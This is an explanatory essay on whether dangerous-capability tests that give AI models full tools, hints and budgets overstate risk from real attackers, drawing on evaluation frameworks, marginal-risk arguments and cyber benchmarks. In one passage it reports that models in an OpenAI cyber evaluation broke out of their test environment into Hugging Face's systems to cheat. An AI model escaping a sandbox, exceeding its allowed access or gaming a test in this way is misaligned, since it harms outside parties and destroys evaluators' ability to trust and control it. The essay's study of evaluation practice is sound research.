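# Do AI capability tests with full tools and budgets overstate the risk from real attackers?

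## What a capability test grants the model, and what its result can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and independent research groups and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run them. The results matter because several companies have said they will add protections or restrict release if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. Test results are part of the evidence on whether a model has reached one.

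Evaluators often run these tests under conditions that favour the model. They switch off its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that a developer uses to prevent misuse. They also supply good software, hints, repeated attempts and a large computing budget. Critics object that few real attackers have these advantages, so the results cause false alarms and needless restrictions. Other researchers worry that determined attackers may in time get more out of a model than the evaluators did, in which case a low score would lead people to underestimate the risk.

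Suppose an evaluator runs the same task twice on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model tries to reach an attack goal, in this case a file on a protected server. In the first run, the model gets the goal, a plain text interface and a single attempt, with its safeguards on. It declines part of the work and gets no further than the first machine. In the second run, the evaluator uses a version of the same model that does not refuse, connects it to standard security software, tells it which machine to start with and allows ten attempts. The model reaches the file in two of them. Both measurements are correct, but a reader who saw only one would call the model either harmless or a competent intruder, depending on which result they saw.

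The runs differ in their affordances, which are the things a test gives a model to work with, such as tools, information, access, time or money. In the table below, a scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. A token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write during a task, and it largely sets the cost of a run.

| What the evaluator can vary | Sparing test | Generous test |
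|---|---|---|
| Information | The goal and nothing else | Documentation, a map of the network, a hint |
| Tools and scaffold | A plain text interface | Specialist software, run through a scaffold |
| Token budget | Enough for a short session | Enough for days of work |
| Number of attempts | One | Ten or more, with any success counted |
| Starting access | None | An account inside the network |
| Safeguards | The same as a customer meets | Off |
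| Further training | None | Extra training on similar tasks |
| Expert help | None | A specialist who corrects mistakes |

A maximal-affordance test gives the model every affordance the evaluator can reasonably supply, usually with safeguards off. Attackers vary in how much of the right-hand column they can match. A customer of a commercial model can pay for a larger token budget but usually can't switch off the company's filters. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model's parameters without the developer's safeguards, so an attacker who downloads one faces no filters. Hints are harder to get, because attackers have to find out for themselves what the evaluator wrote into the instructions.

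The number of attempts can change a test's result even when the model's tools and other resources stay the same. If a model succeeds one time in five, a single run will probably fail, but ten independent runs will include at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even ten failures in ten attempts don't show that the model can't do the task, since they are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success rate of about 26% per attempt.

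### Capability depends on the situation

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, has defined terms for what a system can do with different resources. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines available affordances as the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world. The paper distinguishes three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with a web browser, find a calculator and get the sum right. Adding those numbers is then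 a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

In these terms, the evaluator on the cyber range changed the model's contextual capabilities between runs but not its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues treat refusal as a propensity, a tendency to behave one way rather than another, so a model that refuses an act may still be fully capable of it. A maximal-affordance test is meant to approximate the model's absolute capability. The critics reasonably want to know its contextual capability in the hands of an ordinary criminal, but a criminal's situation can change too. He can buy a tool next month that he lacks today, or copy a scaffold that somebody else has published, and a test that exactly reproduced his present equipment would then be out of date.

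Further training fits this scheme less well than the other rows of the table because it changes the model itself and so can add to its absolute capabilities. Information can similarly add to the capabilities of the system as a whole. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that has no offensive cyber skills of its own but might show them when its instructions include documentation for offensive software. For this reason, evaluators use the broader term elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training.

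### When a result rules danger out

The case for generous testing rests on finding a ceiling, a level of performance that no relevant attacker could exceed with the model. If the ceiling is below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, every weaker attacker is below that level too, and the evaluator need not study each of them. If the ceiling is above the danger level, the result does not yet show how well a typical attacker would perform, since that attacker may fall anywhere beneath the ceiling.

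It helps to write the steps out. Take one attacker, and put all the quantities on the same scale. Let *R* be how well he could do at the real attack with the model's help, *A* how well he could do at the test task with the same help, *E* the evaluator's result, and *T* the danger level. The reassuring conclusion needs the whole chain:

*R* ≤ *A* ≤ *E* < *T*

The first link, *R* ≤ *A*, holds only if the test task is no harder than the real one, and the middle link, *A* ≤ *E*, holds only if the test result is an upper bound on attackers' performance. When both hold and *E* is below *T*, *R* is also below *T* for every attacker the argument covers. When *E* is above *T*, it is still an upper bound on *R*, but it is too high to show that *R* is below *T*. The evaluator has learned that someone with these affordances can do the test task, and must then find out who has them.

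OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, has the same asymmetry. For some evaluations, OpenAI treats a poor result as evidence that the model is still below the next threshold, but does not treat a good result as proof that the model has crossed it.

A sparing test is informative mainly when the model succeeds, whereas a generous test is informative mainly when it fails. If a bare model carries out the attack in one attempt with its safeguards on, nearly every attacker could do the same, and alarm is justified provided the test was no easier than a real attack. If the bare model fails, the result shows very little. An evaluator who runs both tests gets a lower and an upper bound, and the attackers of interest fall somewhere between them.

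*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to explain in detail how anyone could know that a test bounds what attackers can do. It divides an evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or consists of easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that result to the original measure. Under the paper's strict definition, a capability evaluation must produce an upper limit on the model's score on the risk measure in a particular deployment, so a test that only records how well a model happened to do would not qualify.

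To elicit what human attackers could get from a model, the developer hires a red team to stand in for the hostile users it is worried about. The resulting bound is good if the red team is at least as capable as those users, and Redwood Research compares the two groups on labour and skills. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The same team is less capable than the whole open-source community. However, when that community publishes a better scaffold or training method, the red team has access to it as soon as the terrorists do, so the comparison with the terrorists still holds.

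This argument is persuasive for lone terrorists but less so for state intelligence services and perhaps organised criminals, who have years of practice at intrusion that a contractor skilled at prompting may lack. Redwood Research also limits the argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a red team equivalent to all the world's machine-learning researchers working over the coming years. It proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the test as methods advance. That works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can react to a worse result. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so its first test has to allow for everything that users will later invent.

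Whether the test task matches the real one gets less attention. Evaluators commonly ask whether the model can complete an attack alone, but a real attacker does part of the work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. The attacker's expertise, money, access and equipment are a ladder with some rungs already in place, and AI can add more. If an attacker has nine of the ten rungs he needs, a test that requires the model to supply all ten is harder than his actual problem. The model may fail that test completely and still give him enough help to succeed.

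When a test is instead easier than reality, a model's failure is still reassuring. If a model cannot reach the goal in a simulated network where nobody is watching, it is unlikely to do so in a similar network with defenders. A high score is weaker evidence of what the model could do in a real attack, because defenders might have stopped it. Critics fault cyber ranges for omitting defenders, but that omission also makes a model's failure on one more convincing.

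### Uplift, risk and two ways to be wrong

A capability is something the model can do under stated affordances. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Risk depends in addition on how many people try, what stands in their way and how much damage a success would cause. For a group of *N* attackers who each make one attempt, the extra harm to expect from a model is roughly

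*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model, *p*₀ the chance without it, and *H* the harm done by one success. The bracket is the uplift. A model that can carry out an entire attack may add almost nothing for a group that was already able to do so, and a much weaker one may add a great deal for people stuck at a single step. (The formula leaves out one effect: a helpful model may also tempt more people to try, which raises *N*.) CSIS recommends that evaluators start from a named actor and a named outcome, and then ask which bottleneck the model removes and which obstacles remain. A score on a benchmark supplies only part of that.

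Companies' thresholds mix capability and uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model at High needs effective safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI defines High in terms of uplift. The model must give meaningful assistance to novices with a basic technical background, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines High largely in terms of capability, for example whether the model can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A successful run on a cyber range is therefore directly relevant to the cyber threshold, but assessing the biological threshold requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

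The threshold's 2021 baseline can also make it overstate uplift in the sense used here. An attacker in 2026 who lacked one company's model would turn to another company's or to an open-weight model. The first model could help him much more than the tools of 2021 would, but only a little more than those alternatives.

OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for cyberattacks includes the affordances a model is given. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 account of why its model Astra meets that threshold, describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The finding is therefore about a well-equipped model, and omitting that qualification changes the claim.

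A judgement about whether a model gives attackers a dangerous ability can go wrong in two ways.

| | The model does give attackers the ability | The model does not give attackers the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator judges that it does | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The evaluator judges that it does not | False reassurance | Correct reassurance |

Whether a test result is a false alarm or a false reassurance depends on the period it is meant to cover. By October, attackers may have learned to do things with a model that nobody could do with it in March, even though its parameters haven't changed. A reassurance given in March would then be correct for the spring but not for the whole year. People who disagree about whether a test raised a false alarm sometimes have different periods in mind.

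The table classifies judgements, and a judgement can be wrong although the score behind it is right. An error in the score means that the test misstates what the model can do under the conditions the evaluator intended. A badly configured tool or a clumsy scaffold will push the score down. A model that gets hold of the answers will push it up, and CSIS describes a recent case: in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. (As a measurement the evaluation was spoiled, though the break-in was itself rather good evidence of capability.)

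People can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate score. If a model completes an attack with every affordance supplied, that result alone does not show that an average criminal can now complete it. That claim needs evidence about average criminals. Nor does one failure with safeguards on show that attackers cannot use the model. Much of the complaint against maximal-affordance tests is about this kind of error. The way to correct it is to change what people infer, because a less generous test would remove the information that makes a low score reassuring. When the score itself is too low because the elicitation was poor, the evaluator has to test again. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence among the limits of audits, along with the lack of guarantees from tests that only observe behaviour.

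### What the rules ask evaluators to elicit

A capability test can try to extract the most that anyone could get from the model, or the most that realistic attackers could get. OpenAI's approach falls between the two. It wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, and it aims for the high end of what attackers could be expected to elicit. But the methods it prescribes are close to those of a test for the absolute maximum. They include the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Whether the model is also trained further for the test depends on who will have access to it. For example, OpenAI would fine-tune the model if it intended to publish the parameters.

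How generous this is depends on the attacker. A state hacking unit can be expected to use the best scaffolds available, so the two standards nearly coincide. The biological threshold concerns novices, and a novice with an excellent scaffold and a model that never refuses is less common. In that case, the prescribed method gives the model more than the novice probably would, at least as long as the safeguards hold. These passages come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

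In the same section of the framework, OpenAI says it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. The company repeats the point in its governance framework, close to the sentence about ruling thresholds out. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because ruling out a threshold requires an upper bound on capability, and even a high lower bound doesn't provide one.

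In practice, a developer can allow for this with a safety margin. In the notation used earlier, the developer then needs *E* + *m* < *T* rather than just *E* < *T*, where *m* is the most that better elicitation could add while anyone still relies on the result. OpenAI says that it applies safety margins, and that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Setting *m* requires predicting how much other people will improve elicitation. If *m* is too small, the developer risks false reassurance, and if it is very large, almost every capable model will be flagged as dangerous.

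OpenAI also runs cheap tests before expensive ones. Every covered model undergoes automated evaluations, and for each one the company sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. Otherwise, the group can accept that the model has crossed the threshold or order a closer look, which may include expert red teams, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. This is a sensible way to use the automated tests, which are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming one, so their scores alone are poor evidence of danger.

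Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also relied on a margin. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise had to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since restructured the policy. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has separate sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, and provides for outside reviewers to examine the reports.

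These documents began as voluntary policies and now have some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the Code. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

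That uncertainty applies to the wording on elicitation too. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and how companies measure against them. The study looked for commitments and did not judge how well companies carry them out, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tests poorly. But it also found that vague and discretionary language makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has met its commitments. A phrase like "the best presently-available scaffolds" lets the company decide which scaffolds those are.

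## The argument that these tests exaggerate the danger

The complaint against maximal-affordance tests combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. The tests give a model affordances that most attackers lack.
2. Those affordances produce much of the score.
3. The tests omit obstacles that attackers meet.
4. Readers and policymakers treat the score as if it were the risk.
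5. The restrictions that follow cost more than they prevent.

If all five hold, generous testing leads to false alarms and costly policy. None of the works discussed below defends all five, and a reader can accept some without the others. For instance, a test may be unrealistic even though the people who use it understand its limits. Hints or expert tools inflate a score only if the model does much worse without them, which someone has to measure.

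Individual tests fit this description only in part. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that its cyber tests did not reproduce a corporate network with realistic security controls, which supports the premise that tests leave out obstacles. But the same tests gave the model only basic command-line tools, which the report lists as a limitation because many real tasks need specialist software. An attacker could have supplied better tools than Meta did. The critics have a stronger case on budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models kept making progress on its cyber ranges as it raised the token budget, up to the 100 million tokens that was the most it tested.

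### From a cyber score to an attacker's choices

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the fullest version of this argument for cyberattacks. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They start from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps a little in estimating frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It doesn't show whether they will adopt the tool or how much damage they would do with it. They object that many papers nevertheless present success on a task as direct evidence of risk.

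Their framework adds four factors that affect adoption and three that affect impact. They apply it to phishing emails written by a model and to chatbots that answer an attacker's technical questions.

| Factor | Phishing emails | Chatbot as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: lower costs | Yes, the model replaces a writer | No large saving |
| Adoption: larger scale | Keeps operations scalable | No dramatic increase |
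| Adoption: easier entry | Yes | Somewhat, by speeding up learning |
| Adoption: evading defences | Possibly, through better prose | No change |
| Impact: who would use it | Petty criminals to states | A broad range, including state groups |
| Impact: new kinds of attack | No | No, it speeds up known techniques |
| Impact: more people able to attack | Hardly, since writing is a small part of the work | Not many, since users need technical knowledge |

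Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no surge in phishing, though it had seemed an obvious use for AI. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A count by the non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group fell sharply after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains could cut attacks that much, writing the emails was probably not what limited them. Researchers may also have measured the wrong skill. One theory holds that scammers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case fluent prose would help them little.

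This evidence is suggestive, but a count of attacks doesn't show whether each one became cheaper or more convincing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also say that adoption may simply be gradual. Phishing met most of their framework's conditions for adoption and attackers still held back, which is a slight problem for the framework. The list of conditions is useful for deciding what to ask about a capability, but it can't yet be used to predict whether attackers will adopt it.

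Lukošiūtė and Swanda find a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misclassifies them. A paper first posted in 2013 has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on adversarial examples in image classification. After a decade of this research, they knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used the sophisticated form of the technique to cause harm in a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera used cruder methods, such as wearing a mask.

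For their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an operation. They phrased the questions neutrally and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, five times each. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the questions. Claude and GPT-4 answered a little over half correctly, and Gemini a third. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the help was modest, enabled no new kind of attack and was useful mainly to people who already had some skill. The compliance and accuracy figures alone could make the risk seem greater.

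That rating is a judgement. The study never compared people with a chatbot to people with only a search engine, although it recommends such baselines. The questions also left out whole stages of an attack, including the initial break-in. An automatic grader judged some answers by looking for expected strings of text.

The models in the case study answered simple questions with no scaffold and with their safeguards on. This was not a maximal-affordance test, so the results can't show that generous conditions inflate scores. They do support the premise about readers, since a score can mislead even when the model had nothing that an ordinary customer lacks. The compliance rates also weaken one part of the critics' case. Compliance fell to between 64% and 81% when a request stated its malicious purpose, but neutral wording mostly avoided refusals. Switching off refusals would therefore have given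 an attacker little extra help with small technical questions, at least in those models.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't claim that benchmarks always overstate the risk, since an evaluator's scaffold is only one configuration and attackers may build better ones. They thought the agent systems of early 2025 took great skill to assemble, and advised evaluators to watch for when that changed. Cost could also affect the risk. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as people on tasks both could do. They answer the objection that broad testing gives early warning of unpredicted threats by saying that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They also asked for more data on what attackers do, and companies have since published some, including *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which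 analyses a year of misuse.

### Obstacles outside the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They contend that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious page or attachment, and the model that writes the email never sees the page. The model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. They think biology is similar. Much of the information is on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. Most of the questions a would-be attacker asks along the way are about biology in general.

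Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences, such as email scanners, belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. This supports the premise that tests omit obstacles, because a test that gives a model a writing task and grades the prose doesn't include those scanners. However, the essay is mainly about refusals. A model's inability to recognise misuse is a reason to doubt safeguards, and weak safeguards help attackers.

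*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket claim. It argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes care. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions for a few cases, such as child sexual abuse material, where the content is harmful however it is used.

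People who cite the essay against capability tests tend to overlook its advice on red teaming. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, which they say may require better offensive systems than evaluators have built. They add that developers have little reason to build the strongest possible system, since a developer might find a danger it cannot remove and then have to admit that it released the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead the work. Their criticism is compatible with tests that provide ample tools and budgets, and if they are right about incentives, developers' own tests may be too weak.

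### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses "marginal risk" to mean the additional risk a model poses to society compared with existing technology or some other reference point. The paper is about open-weight models, but the idea applies to any release. Marginal risk is close to uplift, but it covers society as a whole and accounts for how defenders respond.

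An analyst using the framework of Kapoor and colleagues has six tasks: identify the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, produce evidence of the added risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. A maximal-affordance test contributes to the fourth task but cannot complete it, because it has no comparison group. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. But it does not establish, on its own, that open models increase the risk.

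The framework can also show that a risk is substantial. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since open models had made such images much easier to produce and there was plenty of documented harm. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had capable tools. For that low rating, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly alter the balance between attack and defence. They also relied partly on the absence of known cases at the time. A rating from early 2024 therefore can't settle the question for the models of 2026.

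Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a growing risk. Suppose ten successive models each raise attackers' chance of success by one percentage point. Each release looks almost harmless on its own, but together they add ten points. The comparison helps a developer decide about one release, while a government planning its defences needs to know the total.

### From a test score to expected attacks

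A small calculation shows how far a score can be from a risk. All the numbers in it are invented. A model succeeds at a simulated attack in 0.6 of its attempts. The chance that an attacker assembles the same set-up as the evaluator is 0.05. Real targets have defenders, who reduce the success rate to 0.2 of what it was in the test. The chance of success per attempt is then

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.006

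which is a hundredth of the score. Anyone who read 0.6 as the probability that an attack succeeds would be wrong by a factor of 100. But if attackers make a thousand attempts, they can still expect six successes, and if each success shuts down a hospital, six is a lot. A low rate per attempt does not make the total harm small.

The multiplication assumes that an attacker without the evaluator's set-up always fails. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the share of attempts made with the full set-up, *s*₁ and *s*₀ the test success rates with the full and the weaker set-up, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ the corresponding factors for defended targets. The chance per attempt becomes

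*q* *s*₁ *d*₁ + (1 − *q*) *s*₀ *d*₀

If the weaker set-up succeeds in 10% of test attempts and defenders are equally effective against it, the second term is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.019. The total rises to 0.025, or 25 expected successes in a thousand attempts, about three-quarters of them by attackers without the evaluator's tools and budget. The critics are right to want a test with fewer tools and a smaller budget, since estimating *s*₀ would require one, but the result may raise the estimated risk above the simple product.

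Other assumptions can fail too. Attackers skilled enough to assemble the full set-up are probably also better at getting past defenders, so an average defence factor may be too low for them. They can also choose weakly defended targets. And *q* can change quickly. If somebody publishes a scaffold and *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the calculation gives 60 successes instead of six, even though the model hasn't changed. The calculation can also overstate the risk, because some of the six attacks might have succeeded without AI. If the same people would have managed four with their existing tools, the marginal risk is two successful attacks.

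Some researchers do attempt this kind of estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a procedure for estimating how AI assistance affects the success and impact of cybercrime. Part of the procedure involves prompting a language model to act as an expert forecaster and estimate what solving a benchmark task implies about a model's wider abilities. Writing the steps down lets readers see and dispute the assumptions. But the resulting numbers are still judgements, and a precise-looking figure made by multiplying several guesses can mislead people as easily as a raw score.

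### How policymakers respond, and what restrictions cost

The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to a few large technology companies, offers likely examples of people treating test scores as a measure of risk. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited Anthropic's own assessments and independent evaluations, and urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* describes a US administration proposal for mandatory vetting before release, similar to the approval of new drugs. Other responses were calmer. OODA Loop's *Mythos AI may be a cybersecurity threat* carried the view that the model "follows the rules of the game".

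Lukošiūtė and Swanda's complaint about confusing a score with a risk is better supported against research papers than against policymakers in this case. According to the Maryland commentary, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including previously unknown ones in code already in use. A government could reasonably respond to that result about real systems without believing that a success rate on a cyber range is the probability of an attack.

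The main statement of the argument about costs is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). It develops a claim from their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. They have not dropped their earlier position. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays up to August 2026, still lists both 2024 works among their foundations.

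Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on AI could last long. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive, but they worked to some degree because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, probably through licensing. The burden would fall on companies and legitimate users. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as payments to people who report software flaws and better screening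 of orders for synthetic DNA.

The essay concedes that attackers, unlike companies, can do harm with a new tool without first going through slow organisational adoption. It also accepts that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies face real risk because their defences are poor. It says limiting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

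Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate the downsides of restrictions or the harm they prevent, so the last premise remains an argument from history and principle. It is a strong argument against permanent controls but much weaker against a delay of a few months, whose value depends on how defenders use the time. In the invented example, if a delay let defenders cut the defence factor from 0.2 to 0.1 before the model spread, three of the six expected attacks would fail. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, so it is uncertain whether defenders would use the months well.

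## How much hints, tools and budget add to a score

Evaluators can test the critics' second premise, that generous affordances produce much of the score, by running the same model on the same tasks twice and changing one affordance. Researchers have made several such comparisons for cyberattacks since 2024, and most showed large effects. But a large effect is a reason to discount a score only if attackers would lack the affordance, so it also matters who can get it and at what price.

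### Hints

The best-known comparison is from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a security flaw that is public but that some organisations have not yet fixed. Fang and colleagues collected 15, including 14 from a public database that gives a short description of each flaw. They ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold with a web browser, a terminal and a code interpreter. Given five tries at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

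The sample of 15 is small, but a fall from 13 to one is too large to put down to chance. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them, so the description seems to have helped it carry out the attack as well as find the flaw. Attackers can read the same database, so the 87% is the more relevant figure for attacks on an organisation that is slow to install fixes, while the 7% is a better guide to flaws that nobody has published.

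*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built its tasks from 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay to people who report flaws. Each agent (a model running in a scaffold) had up to three attempts. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the tasks when it had to find a flaw by itself and on 67.5% when it had the full bug report. For an agent using GPT-4.1, the rates were 0% and 55%. However, agents with the report also received a program that checked for success, and they had to exploit one named flaw, whereas the unaided agents could look for any flaw the benchmark covered.

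Zhang and colleagues also tried a much smaller hint, naming only the general category of weakness. Without it, their eight agents found flaws that had carried $9,700 in rewards, and the total rose to $18,705 when the hint was given. An attacker with a larger budget could do without this kind of hint by trying each category in turn, since there are fewer than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues liken this to spending more computing power on the task. It could be expensive, though the attacker would presumably start with the most common categories.

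*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects and tested models with four levels of information. At level 0 the model gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash it causes, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1, and its success rate was much higher still at levels 2 and 3.

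The level 0 score understates what a model can find unaided, because the model gets credit only for the intended flaw, while an attacker could use any flaw. Wang and colleagues also had agents search 431 current projects without any descriptions. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7.

Researchers disagree about which of these levels is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats level 1 as the most realistic and the two higher levels as leaking parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues defend level 3, arguing that attackers routinely study new fixes to attack systems that haven't installed them. The disagreement is about which attack the test should represent. Supplying the fix gives the answer away if the test represents attacks made before its release, but real attackers also have the fix once the developers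 release it.

Scores on CyberGym have risen steeply since 2025. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports scores for three recent open models: 70.7% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 80.6% for GLM-5.3 and 82.9% for Kimi K3. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which compiles published results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. A single score doesn't show how much the description still contributes. Small differences between these scores may also mean little. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) audited the tasks and judged the materials inconsistent in 22.4% of them. In 110 tasks, the description and the fix both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash.

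*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on graded hints with a recent model. It tested six systems, all with the same standard security tools and step limit, on 110 flaws in 15 web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. Its score on the web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0% when it was told the location and type of each flaw. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it was given a map and details of known weaknesses.

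| Comparison | Model | Sample and scoring | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 flaws, any success in five tries | 7% | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 bug bounties, any success in three tries | 5% | 67.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,507 flaws | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 110 flaws, average of three tries | 16.1% | 33.0% |
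| Liu and colleagues, 2026, networks | GPT-5.5 | Eight networks, average of three tries | 31.7% | 46.3% |

Hints raised the score in every row, by between 6 and 80 percentage points. They multiplied it by about twelve in the oldest comparison and by about two or less in the newest, but this isn't evidence of a trend because the tasks, hints and scoring all differ. A score from a test with hints means little unless the evaluator says what the hints were.

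### Tools and further training

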